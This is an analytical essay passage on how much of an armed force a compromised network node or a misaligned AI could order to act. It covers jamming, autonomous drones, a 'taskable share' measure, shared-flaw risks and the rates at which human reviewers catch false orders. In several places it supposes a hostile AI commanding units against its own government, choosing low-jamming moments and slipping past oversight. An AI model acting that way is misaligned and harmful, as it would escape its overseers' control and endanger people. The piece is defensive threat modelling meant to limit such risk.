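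Software can keep a headquarters working through a break in the link by giving each command post its own copy of the map. The copies exchange changes when the link returns. Until then a copy gets out of date, so a position marked as enemy at noon may hold friendly troops by four. A false marker that an intruder plants at the center won't reach the cut-off copy during the break, but it may arrive automatically a few seconds after the link is restored. Staff have a chance to notice it if the software shows what changed and who changed it, but software that only replaces old entries with new ones erases the clean copy.

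Forces also use several paths, so a message can go by satellite if the radio fails. Ukrainian developers have tried this with ground robots, where the main difficulty is keeping a link. Kostiuk and colleagues describe mesh networks, in which robots and radios pass messages along for one another, as well as relay drones and Starlink. Each has a weakness. For example, the enemy can easily spot relay drones, and Starlink can lose its connection under trees. Kuragina thinks Ukraine's most realistic alternative to Starshield is to combine several channels with more autonomous drones, since building its own satellite network would take years.

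A fiber-optic drone unwinds a thin cable behind it that carries video back and commands out, so it needs no radio signal that a jammer could attack. Russia began making these drones in large numbers in November 2024. They typically fly 10 to 25 kilometers, though a few reports give ranges of 50 or even 65. The cable makes the drone heavier, slower and harder to steer.

Other drones carry a small computer and camera for the end of the flight. The pilot picks a target and hands over control for the last few hundred meters. The software then steers the drone to the target, even if the link fails. Basic versions follow a patch of contrast in the image, such as a dark truck on snow. More advanced ones use machine learning to distinguish a truck from other objects. The KSE Institute (2025), part of the Kyiv School of Economics, attributes much of the demand for new communications, navigation and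 autonomy to jamming.

### When nobody is jamming

The skeptic's claim assumes that the enemy will be jamming when a hostile AI acts. But jamming fades with distance, and a jammer near Kupiansk has no effect on a barracks in Lviv or Colorado. An AI acting against its own government would mostly need units at home, where links work best. It could also act in peacetime, when nobody is jamming.

An enemy that had taken over the AI would have even less reason to jam the network. If Russia controlled it, for example, Russian jammers would interfere with Russia's own orders, so its commanders would turn them off beforehand wherever those orders needed to get through. A misaligned AI would have no ally to do this, but it could wait for a day with little jamming.

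Armed forces could cut the links themselves. Their jammers can already do this by accident, because they disrupt friendly networks as well as the enemy's. Kostiuk and colleagues say that forces may have to coordinate the use of jammers down to the platoon. A government that wanted to isolate its own units in an emergency would need equipment near the right bases and officers authorized to use it. Those officers would have to receive the order through a channel the AI didn't control. This safeguard would work only if someone had prepared it. Enemy jamming requires no such preparation, but it offers no protection when the jammers are off.

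### What the repairs reconnect

Most remedies for jamming help all messages get through, including harmful ones. If a unit had three separate paths to headquarters, and jamming independently blocked each one 30 percent of the time, all three would be down together only 2.7 percent of the time. A hostile node at headquarters could then reach the unit about 97 percent of the time, instead of 70 percent with one path. Real failures often coincide, so the extra paths would help both legitimate and hostile senders less than this. Buying the paths from different companies would make it harder for any one company to cut the unit off, but would not stop false orders from headquarters.

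A weak link can be worse than a good link or no link at all. A poor connection carrying 10,000 bits a second can deliver a 1,000-character strike order in less than a second, but live video needs a link perhaps a hundred times faster. As jamming increases, a crew may lose its video before it stops receiving orders. During the July 2025 outage, Ukrainian crews lost their video but still flew missions. An artilleryman cited by Kuragina said that without a live feed, gunners would have to rely on coordinates relayed by someone else. False coordinates would then be harder to detect.

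Commanders could require a second source before firing whenever the video is down. They would lose some targets under that rule, and in a hard fight they would be tempted to waive it.

Fiber-optic cable is a partial exception, because it connects one drone to one ground station, and nobody else on the network can steer that drone. An intruder who wanted 1,000 such drones would have to get into 1,000 ground stations or deceive 1,000 pilots. Deceiving them through a shared map might not be hard, but jamming couldn't stop the pilots from checking the target on camera.

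### Beyond the reach of a stop order

A unit that has lost its links can receive neither a hostile node's orders nor an order to stop. How much this matters depends on how long the break lasts and who is inside the unit.

The risk is fairly small if a drone flies only its final approach alone. At 100 kilometers an hour, it covers the last 300 meters in about 11 seconds. A person has already chosen the target, and the main loss is that the operator can no longer turn the drone away if a child runs into view. A drone that flies 100 kilometers alone at 160 kilometers an hour cannot be recalled for more than 37 minutes. If it also picks its own target on arrival, nobody will have checked that choice.

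Isolation also comes too late if an intruder loaded a false target before takeoff, or if the drone's software was misaligned from the start. Jamming would then keep the operators from correcting the problem. According to Kostiuk and colleagues, Ukrainian operators still keep control of lethal decisions, so this is mostly a danger for the next generation of weapons. But losing drones to jamming gives commanders a reason to want those weapons sooner.

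Making drones turn back or land when they lose contact would be a safeguard, but it would let an enemy stop a whole attack by switching on a jammer. A better rule might let a drone finish an attack that a person has approved, within a set area and before a set time, but not choose a new target. The drone could enforce the time limit without a radio link, so jamming couldn't block it. The rule would still allow an attack that someone had approved by mistake, and it would work only if the mission software couldn't change it.

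The possible breaks differ a great deal in what they leave behind:

| What loses its link | Whether a hostile node could still task it | Who could still stop it |
|---|---|---|
| A crewed unit with orders that state their purpose | Not until a link returns | Its own officers and soldiers |
| A drone on a fiber-optic cable, after its ground station leaves the network | No | Its pilot |
| A drone in its last few hundred meters | No | Nobody, for about 10 seconds |
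| A drone choosing its own targets | No, but its software or mission may already be bad | Nobody, until a link returns or it runs out of power |

Fragmentation protects in the first two cases because a person inside the separated part can see part of the situation and refuse to go on: the artillery crew can look at the bridge, and the drone's pilot can look at the truck. When software chooses its own targets, losing the link mostly removes oversight. It does prevent one hostile node from redirecting all the drones at once, which would help if the drones' own software were sound. If they all carried the same bad software, they would do the same harm separately, and their owners could no longer call them back.

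## Measuring how much of a force one compromised node could task

A defense ministry deciding whether to connect another system to its network would want to know how much more of the force one compromised node could then order to act. The calculation is short once there is a map of who can give orders to whom. It is harder to draw that map and to estimate how likely a break-in is and how often people would refuse a bad order.

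### Arrows for orders

To work out a node's taskable share (the fraction of a force that it can order to act), draw a dot for every node and every unit, and an arrow from one dot to another wherever the first can give the second an order. Give each unit u a weight, w(u), for how much it can do. Then follow the arrows outward from node v as far as they lead, add up the weights of all the units they lead to, and divide by the weight of the whole force:

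T(v) = (total w(u) of the units reachable from v) ÷ (total w(u) of all units)

A made-up force with a total weight of 100 has two bomber squadrons (25 each), three artillery batteries (10 each) and a destroyer (20). A joint headquarters can give orders to the destroyer, to an air operations center that commands the bombers, and to an artillery headquarters that commands the batteries. The joint headquarters has a taskable share of 100 percent, the air center 50 percent and the artillery headquarters 30 percent. An AI planning tool that can only recommend strikes has a share of zero. If the air center lets the tool task both bomber squadrons directly, the two new arrows raise its share to 50 percent. If staff at the joint headquarters let the tool send orders in their name, to save time on routine messages, its share rises to 100 percent.

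A map of data links would exaggerate how much of the force one node could task. All these nodes exchange data, so a path runs from a supply clerk's tablet to the bombers, and the clerk would score 100 percent. Michele Coscia's textbook, *The Atlas for the Aspiring Network Scientist* (2021), explains that reach is a useless measure when links run both ways, because every node in a connected network can reach every other. A data map does show the routes an intruder might take, but it can't show that a general can task more of the force than a clerk can.

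A ministry could also make the opposite mistake and draw arrows only from official commanders. An administrator who can grant permissions needs an arrow to every unit those permissions cover. Servers that hold a headquarters' signing key or can load new software onto a weapon need arrows too. The arrows also depend on the kind of order. A headquarters that can tell a drone crew to photograph a bridge may lack the authority to make them bomb it, so the ministry would need separate maps for different kinds of order, such as strikes and movements.

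The measured share depends on how units are weighted as much as on the arrows. In a force with 900 reconnaissance drones and 100 armed ones, a node that can task all the reconnaissance drones and nothing else has a 90 percent share if every drone counts equally, but no share of the force's striking power. A ministry worried about a coup should give an infantry battalion near the capital more weight than a submarine, while one worried about a sudden attack on another country should give the submarine more.

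Network scientists already use a similar measure. Mones, Vicsek and Vicsek (2012), in *Hierarchy measure for complex networks*, defined a node's "local reaching centrality" as the proportion of other nodes it can reach along outgoing arrows, which is taskable share with every node weighted equally. They calculated it for artificial networks of 2,000 nodes. In a tree, roughly the shape of a textbook chain of command, very few nodes could reach most of the others. In random networks with an average of only three links per node, most nodes could reach a large part of the network. Armies don't assign authority at random, but the comparison suggests that a fairly small number of sideways arrows between services could make many more nodes worth capturing.

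Mones and colleagues also define a version for links of different strengths, which averages the strengths along each path. Averaging would be misleading here. If an order has a 90 percent chance of getting through one headquarters and a 10 percent chance of getting through the next, the average is 50 percent, but the order has only a 9 percent chance of getting through both.

### Ten systems or one hub

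Taskable share measures how much of a force a node could task once an attacker has compromised it. To compare whole designs, a ministry also has to consider how likely an attacker is to compromise each node. Suppose a force runs on ten separate systems, each controlling 10 percent of it, and an attacker has an independent 30 percent chance of getting into each one. (These numbers are invented, as are all the probabilities in the examples that follow.) On average, the attacker gets 30 percent of the force. The chance of getting all of it is 0.3¹⁰, or about 6 in a million. The chance of getting at least one system is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97 percent.

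The table compares this force with five others.

| Design | Average loss | Chance of losing at least a tenth | At least half | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten independent systems, 30% risk each | 30% | 97% | 15% | 0.0006% |
| One hub, 30% risk | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| One hub, 5% risk | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| A 5% hub added to the ten old systems | 34% | 97% | 19% | 5% |
| Ten systems, with a 10% chance of a flaw that opens all of them | 30% | 93% | 14% | 10% |
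| Ten systems from two suppliers, five each | 30% | 51% | 51% | 9% |

The first two designs have the same average loss, but which one is safer depends on how much of the force the attacker needs. If the attacker needs all of it, ten independent systems are safer than any hub that engineers could realistically build, because the hub's risk of compromise would have to be below 6 in a million to beat them. If half is enough, a hub is safer once its risk falls below 15 percent. If a tenth is enough, which in a small army might be the few battalions that some past coups needed, even the badly defended hub is safer, because the attacker has ten systems to try and needs to compromise only one.

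This supports the case for integration more than the argument about accidental protection would suggest. A hub with a 5 percent risk of compromise does better than the separate systems on every measure except the chance of losing everything. But that 5 percent has to reflect the attackers the hub will face. A spy agency might spend years trying to break into a hub that commands the whole force, even if it would never bother with a single supply system.

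The comparison also assumes that the hub replaces the old systems, but a ministry is likely to run both for years. If each unit still accepts orders through its old system, and those systems are as weak as before, the hub only adds another way in. The average loss then rises from 30 percent to about 34 percent, and the chance of losing everything rises from almost zero to 5 percent. The hub reduces the danger only if units stop accepting orders through the old systems, or if its staff use shared monitoring to make those systems harder to break into.

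### When the systems share a flaw

The 6-in-a-million figure holds only if each system is compromised independently of the others. Suppose instead that there is a 10 percent chance that all ten systems contain the same flaw and the attacker knows it. Otherwise, the attacker has to break into each one separately, with a 22 percent chance of success each time. Each system's overall risk is still 30 percent (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.22). The chance of losing half the force also hardly changes, but the chance of losing all of it rises to 10 percent, about 17,000 times the earlier figure and twice the figure for the well-defended hub.

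Testers who examined each system alone would report a 30 percent risk in both cases and miss the difference. To see it, they would have to look at what the systems share, such as code libraries, login services, cloud hosts and signature methods. A 10 percent risk of a shared flaw affects the chance of total loss far more than whether each system's own risk is 20 or 30 percent.

Adding a second supplier can make losing the whole force less likely but losing at least half of it more likely. Suppose two suppliers each built five of the ten systems, and an attacker who finds a way into one of a supplier's systems can get into all of them. Compared with one supplier building all ten, the chance of losing the whole force falls from 30 percent to 9 percent. But the chance of losing at least half rises from 30 percent to 51 percent, because the attacker can get half from either supplier. Five suppliers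 with two systems each would bring that chance down to about 16 percent, close to the figure for ten independent systems.

The same arithmetic applies if all ten systems use the same misaligned AI model to issue orders. Coordination would be harder among the copies than through a single hub, but they might all react to the same public event.

### Broken links and human reviewers

A taskable share of 100 percent means that a node could send an order to every unit. Some units will be out of contact, and people in others will refuse. The share of the force that would move can be estimated by multiplying the taskable share by the fraction of links that are working and by the fraction of false orders that get past review. If a hub can reach every unit, 60 percent of its links are working and reviewers pass 10 percent of false orders, the hub could move 1 × 0.6 × 0.1, or 6 percent of the force.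 If the reviewers see only the hub's picture of the battlefield and pass 80 percent of false orders, it could move 48 percent.

In this example, giving reviewers an independent source of information cuts the share of the force that a compromised hub could task by a factor of eight. That can matter more than keeping intruders out. A hub with a 30 percent chance of compromise and good reviewers exposes an average of 1.8 percent of the force (0.3 × 6 percent), while a hub with a 5 percent chance of compromise and poor reviewers exposes 2.4 percent (0.05 × 48 percent). Better reviewers would also help if the AI at the hub were misaligned, a case in which better logins would be no help.

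The 6 percent is an average, and the actual share of the force that obeys could be much higher or lower. If one officer reviews an order that goes to everybody, there is a 10 percent chance that 60 percent of the force obeys it and a 90 percent chance that nobody does. If every unit has its own reviewer, about 6 percent of the force will probably obey, and reviewers who reject the order can raise the alarm. If a false order reaches six units with separate reviewers, and each reviewer has a 10 percent chance of passing it, the chance that nobody objects is one in a million. If each has an 80 percent chance of passing it, the chance that nobody objects is 26 percent, or up to 80 percent if they all believe the order for the same reason.

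A reviewer's objection to a false order helps little if the hub can simply send another. Even a reviewer who catches nine out of ten false orders has a 65 percent chance of missing at least one in ten attempts. Someone therefore needs the authority to disconnect the hub after the first clearly false order.

### Networks that lose nodes

Most research on network robustness is about losing nodes. Albert, Jeong and Barabási (2000), in *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, compared networks whose nodes all have about the same number of links with networks in which a few hubs have very many. They removed nodes either at random or starting with the most connected. In an artificial network with hubs, removing 5 percent of the nodes at random didn't lengthen the paths between the rest, but removing the 5 percent with the most links doubled the paths' length. The network fell apart when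 about 18 percent of the nodes had been removed, starting with the most connected. On a map of the Internet with 6,209 nodes, this took the removal of only about 3 percent, or fewer than 200 nodes.

These results explain why an enemy with missiles would look for the hubs, but they are much less informative about an enemy who wants to use one. If commanders discover that a hub is compromised and cut it off, Albert and colleagues' measure would count this as damage, even though the hub could no longer task anyone. Their method is still useful for estimating how badly disconnecting the hub would fragment the force. If it would leave groups that cannot communicate with each other, commanders will hesitate to do it, and a hostile AI would gain time.

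Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, studied two networks that depend on each other, such as power stations that need computers for control and computers that need the stations for electricity. In their model, each node has a partner in the other network and fails if its partner fails or if it loses contact with its own network's main cluster. One failure can therefore spread back and forth between the networks. By their formulas, a single random network with an average of four links per node keeps a main cluster until it has lost 75 percent of its nodes at random. For two interdependent networks of the same kind, the limit is about 39 percent.

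Interdependent networks can also collapse abruptly, whereas a single network's main cluster shrinks continuously toward zero, according to *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020), a review of this research. Hubs add to the risk because a well-connected node in one network may depend on a poorly connected node in the other. A joined force could have this problem if its radios and its cloud depend on each other.

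Real nodes depend on each other less strictly than the model assumes, because a headquarters can run on a generator for a few days. A bigger limitation here is that the model's nodes either work or fail, and none sends false messages. A collapse would also leave a hostile hub with nobody to command, but an attacker who already controlled a few battalions might cause one deliberately to stop the rest of the force from responding.

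### More kill chains, more reach

Military researchers use measures closer to fighting. *Robustness of double-layer group-dependent combat network with cascading failure* (2022) measures the size of the largest connected piece after nodes fail and counts the complete chains from gathering intelligence through a command decision to an attack. *Complex Electromagnetic Space Combat System-of-systems Modeling and Key Node Identification Method* (2025) sorts nodes into sensors, deciders, jammers and targets, and looks for the key ones. In *Criticality-Based Dynamic Topology Optimization for Enhancing Aerial-Marine Swarm Resilience* (2025), an attacker can infer which nodes matter most in a swarm of drones and uncrewed boats, and destroys those nodes or jams their links. The swarm rearranges its connections.

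The military gain from more links is real. The Mitchell Institute's *Critical Attributes that Create a Kill Chain Advantage* (2023) argues that more compatible and better connected nodes offer more possible paths to a target, so a force can lose some of them and keep fighting. But these measures can improve while the danger from a captured node grows. Take a force with six sensors, three headquarters and six weapons, and count every combination of one sensor, one headquarters and one weapon as a kill chain:

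| Arrangement | Kill chains | Weapons each headquarters can task | Weapons left idle if one headquarters is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate services | 12 | 2 of 6 | 2 |
| Shared sensors, separate weapons | 36 | 2 of 6 | 2 |
| Shared sensors, one backup headquarters per weapon | 72 | 4 of 6 | 0 |
| Everything joined | 108 | 6 of 6 | 0 |

Joining everything multiplies the number of kill chains by nine, but it lets an intruder in any one headquarters task every weapon. Sharing only the sensors triples the number of chains without increasing the share of weapons that any one headquarters can task, although a false sighting could then mislead all three headquarters. If each weapon has one backup headquarters, losing any single headquarters leaves no weapon idle, and each headquarters still cannot task a third of the weapons. A ministry that counted only kill chains would choose the last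 row, but it might well choose the third if it also counted the weapons each headquarters could task.

China's researchers are working on similar problems. In July 2026, CNA, an American defense research organization, published a study of articles by analysts tied to China's military and security agencies about kill chains and "kill webs", which offer several paths to a target. The study also describes "kill meshes", which have so many possible paths that algorithms must choose among them. Chinese researchers build mathematical models of the nodes, propose performance measures and run simulations. Almost half the articles acknowledged government or military funding. CNA found little in them about kill webs in use, though it noted that China would probably keep such work secret.

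CNA lists a dozen qualities that these researchers want in a future kill web, including speed, redundancy and the ability to heal and organize itself, but not a limit on what a captured node could order. A mesh would make that limit harder to calculate because the arrows would change whenever an algorithm picked a new path. The ministry would have to draw every arrow the algorithm was allowed to create, not just those that existed on the day of the audit.

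### What controllability measures

Research on network controllability fits this question poorly, although its name sounds the most relevant. In *Controllability of complex networks*, Liu, Slotine and Barabási (2011) applied control theory, in which a system is controllable if suitable inputs can take it from any state to any other in a finite time. They calculated the smallest number of "driver nodes" that someone would have to control directly to make a network controllable. They found this number by choosing as many arrows between nodes as possible so that no two shared a starting point or an end point. Every node that no chosen arrow points to needs its own input.

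By this measure, someone would need to control about 80 percent of the nodes in networks of genes that regulate one another, but only 1 to 4 percent in several networks of people within an organization. The driver nodes also tended not to be hubs. That seems wrong for armies, since it would mean an attacker should ignore the headquarters and go after poorly connected units.

This happens because the model limits what a hub can do. *Control centrality and hierarchical structure in complex networks* (2012), by the same three researchers, measures how much of a network a single node can control. Suppose a headquarters has arrows to 100 units that have no arrows of their own. Its taskable share is 100 percent, but its "control centrality" is 2 out of 101, because it can put any one unit into any state but cannot do so for all of them at once. Mones and colleagues trace this kind of result to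 an assumption that each node sends the same signal to all its neighbors. A real headquarters can send each unit a different order, and someone who only wanted the army to stay in its barracks could send every unit the same order.

Changing the assumptions can reverse the results. In *Controlling edge dynamics in complex networks* (2011), Nepusz and Vicsek modelled control of the links instead of the nodes, so that a node can send different signals along different links. Mones and colleagues found that more hierarchical networks were generally easier to control under this model, whereas they were generally harder to control under the original one. In *Nodal dynamics, not degree distributions, determine the structural controllability of complex networks* (2011), Cowan, Chastain and colleagues objected that Liu and colleagues had assumed that a node's state never changes without outside influence.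 Real nodes usually drift back toward some resting state. When the model includes this drift, a single input signal can control almost any network if it is fed in at enough points to reach every node.

The number of inputs needed for full control is a poor basis for military policy, because changing one assumption can reduce it from 80 percent of the nodes to a single input. An attacker also needs less than full control, since they can take over a force without being able to put every unit into any state they choose.

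### How an intruder gets to the node

An attack graph maps the steps by which an intruder could move through a system, such as stealing a password, logging in to a server and then using a flaw to become its administrator. Analysts can summarize these graphs in many ways. *A Predictive Framework for Cyber Security Analytics using Attack Graphs* (2015) lists the length of the shortest path to the intruder's goal, the number of paths, their average length, and scores based on the probability of each step. *Enterprise Cyber Resiliency Against Lateral Movement* (2019) measures the fraction of computers that an intruder could reach from the first ones compromised.

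Herttuainen, Kuikka and Kaski (2025), in *Integrating Network and Attack Graphs for Service-Centric Impact Analysis*, combine the attack graph with a map of the network. They multiply the chance that an intruder's traffic can get from one machine to the next by the chance that the flaw there is exploitable. If those chances are 60 and 50 percent, the step succeeds 30 percent of the time. They tried a range of values for the first chance instead of estimating it, and took the second from standard severity scores for software flaws. They also note that experts often have to build attack graphs by hand, which would be a huge job for an entire armed force.

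*Measuring Ransomware Lateral Movement Susceptibility via Privilege-Weighted Adjacency Matrix Exponentiation* (Tyagi and Murugesan, 2025) avoids some of that work by scoring types of connection instead of individual flaws. A remote login service gets a high score, because an intruder with a valid password can take over the machine and move on, while a database connection gets a low one. The paper uses these scores to calculate a "blast radius", the expected percentage of machines that an intruder starting from an average machine would compromise. Tyagi and Murugesan work for a company that sells network security, so they have an interest in showing that segmentation works, but anyone can check the mathematics.

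Two features of their method would need changing for military use. They treat different routes to the same machine as independent, which they acknowledge can be wrong when one stolen password opens several. Two routes that each work half the time give a 75 percent chance of getting in if they are independent, but only 50 percent if both depend on the same password. They also average over starting points, which can hide the node that a ministry worried about takeover should care about most. In a network of 100 nodes where 99 reach only themselves and one reaches everything, the average blast radius is about 2 percent, even though that one node's is 100 percent.

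Attack graphs can help estimate how an intruder would get to a node, and taskable share measures what the intruder could then order. Neither does both, so an analyst could combine them by using an attack graph to find which sets of nodes an intruder might capture together, and then finding all the units that each set could task. Adding the nodes' shares instead could count units twice, because two headquarters with a share of 50 percent each might command the same half of the force or different halves. For a misaligned AI, the analyst can skip the first step because the AI is already at its node.

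### The data a ministry would need

A laptop could follow the arrows in a map of a million nodes within minutes, but collecting the data for the map would be much harder. Engineers would have to start from the weapons, because an organization chart would miss the update servers, old radios and forgotten maintenance accounts. For each weapon, they would list every source whose orders it accepts and how it checks those orders. They would then do the same for each source until they reached people or machines that take orders from nobody.

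The ministry would also need an inventory of what its systems share, including software components, suppliers, hosts, login services, keys and AI models. Contractors may resist handing over a full list of components. Without the inventory, the ministry can't tell whether its ten systems belong in the first row of the table or the fifth.

The ministry could measure how well people review orders by slipping false ones into exercises. Some reviewers should have only the shared picture and others an independent source, so that the ministry can compare the two groups. If reviewers catch all of 30 false orders, the true rate at which they would pass one could still be close to 10 percent. To be fairly confident that the rate is below 1 percent, the ministry would need about 300 trials without a miss. Reviewers who know that an exercise will contain false orders will also be more suspicious than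 usual.

The chance of a break-in will remain the least reliable number. Friendly hackers can show that a system is easy to get into, but their failure doesn't prove that a foreign intelligence service would fail too, and nobody has a good way to estimate the chance that an AI model is misaligned. The ministry could repeat the calculation with probabilities of 5, 15 and 30 percent and see whether its decision changes. It could start with taskable share, which doesn't depend on any of these probabilities, and recalculate it for every node before approving each new connection.

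A finished map would show an enemy which nodes to attack. The ministry should keep it off the network it describes and let few people see all of it. Without naming the node, the ministry could still tell legislators the largest share of the force that any single node could task, and whether that share has gone up or down since the previous year.
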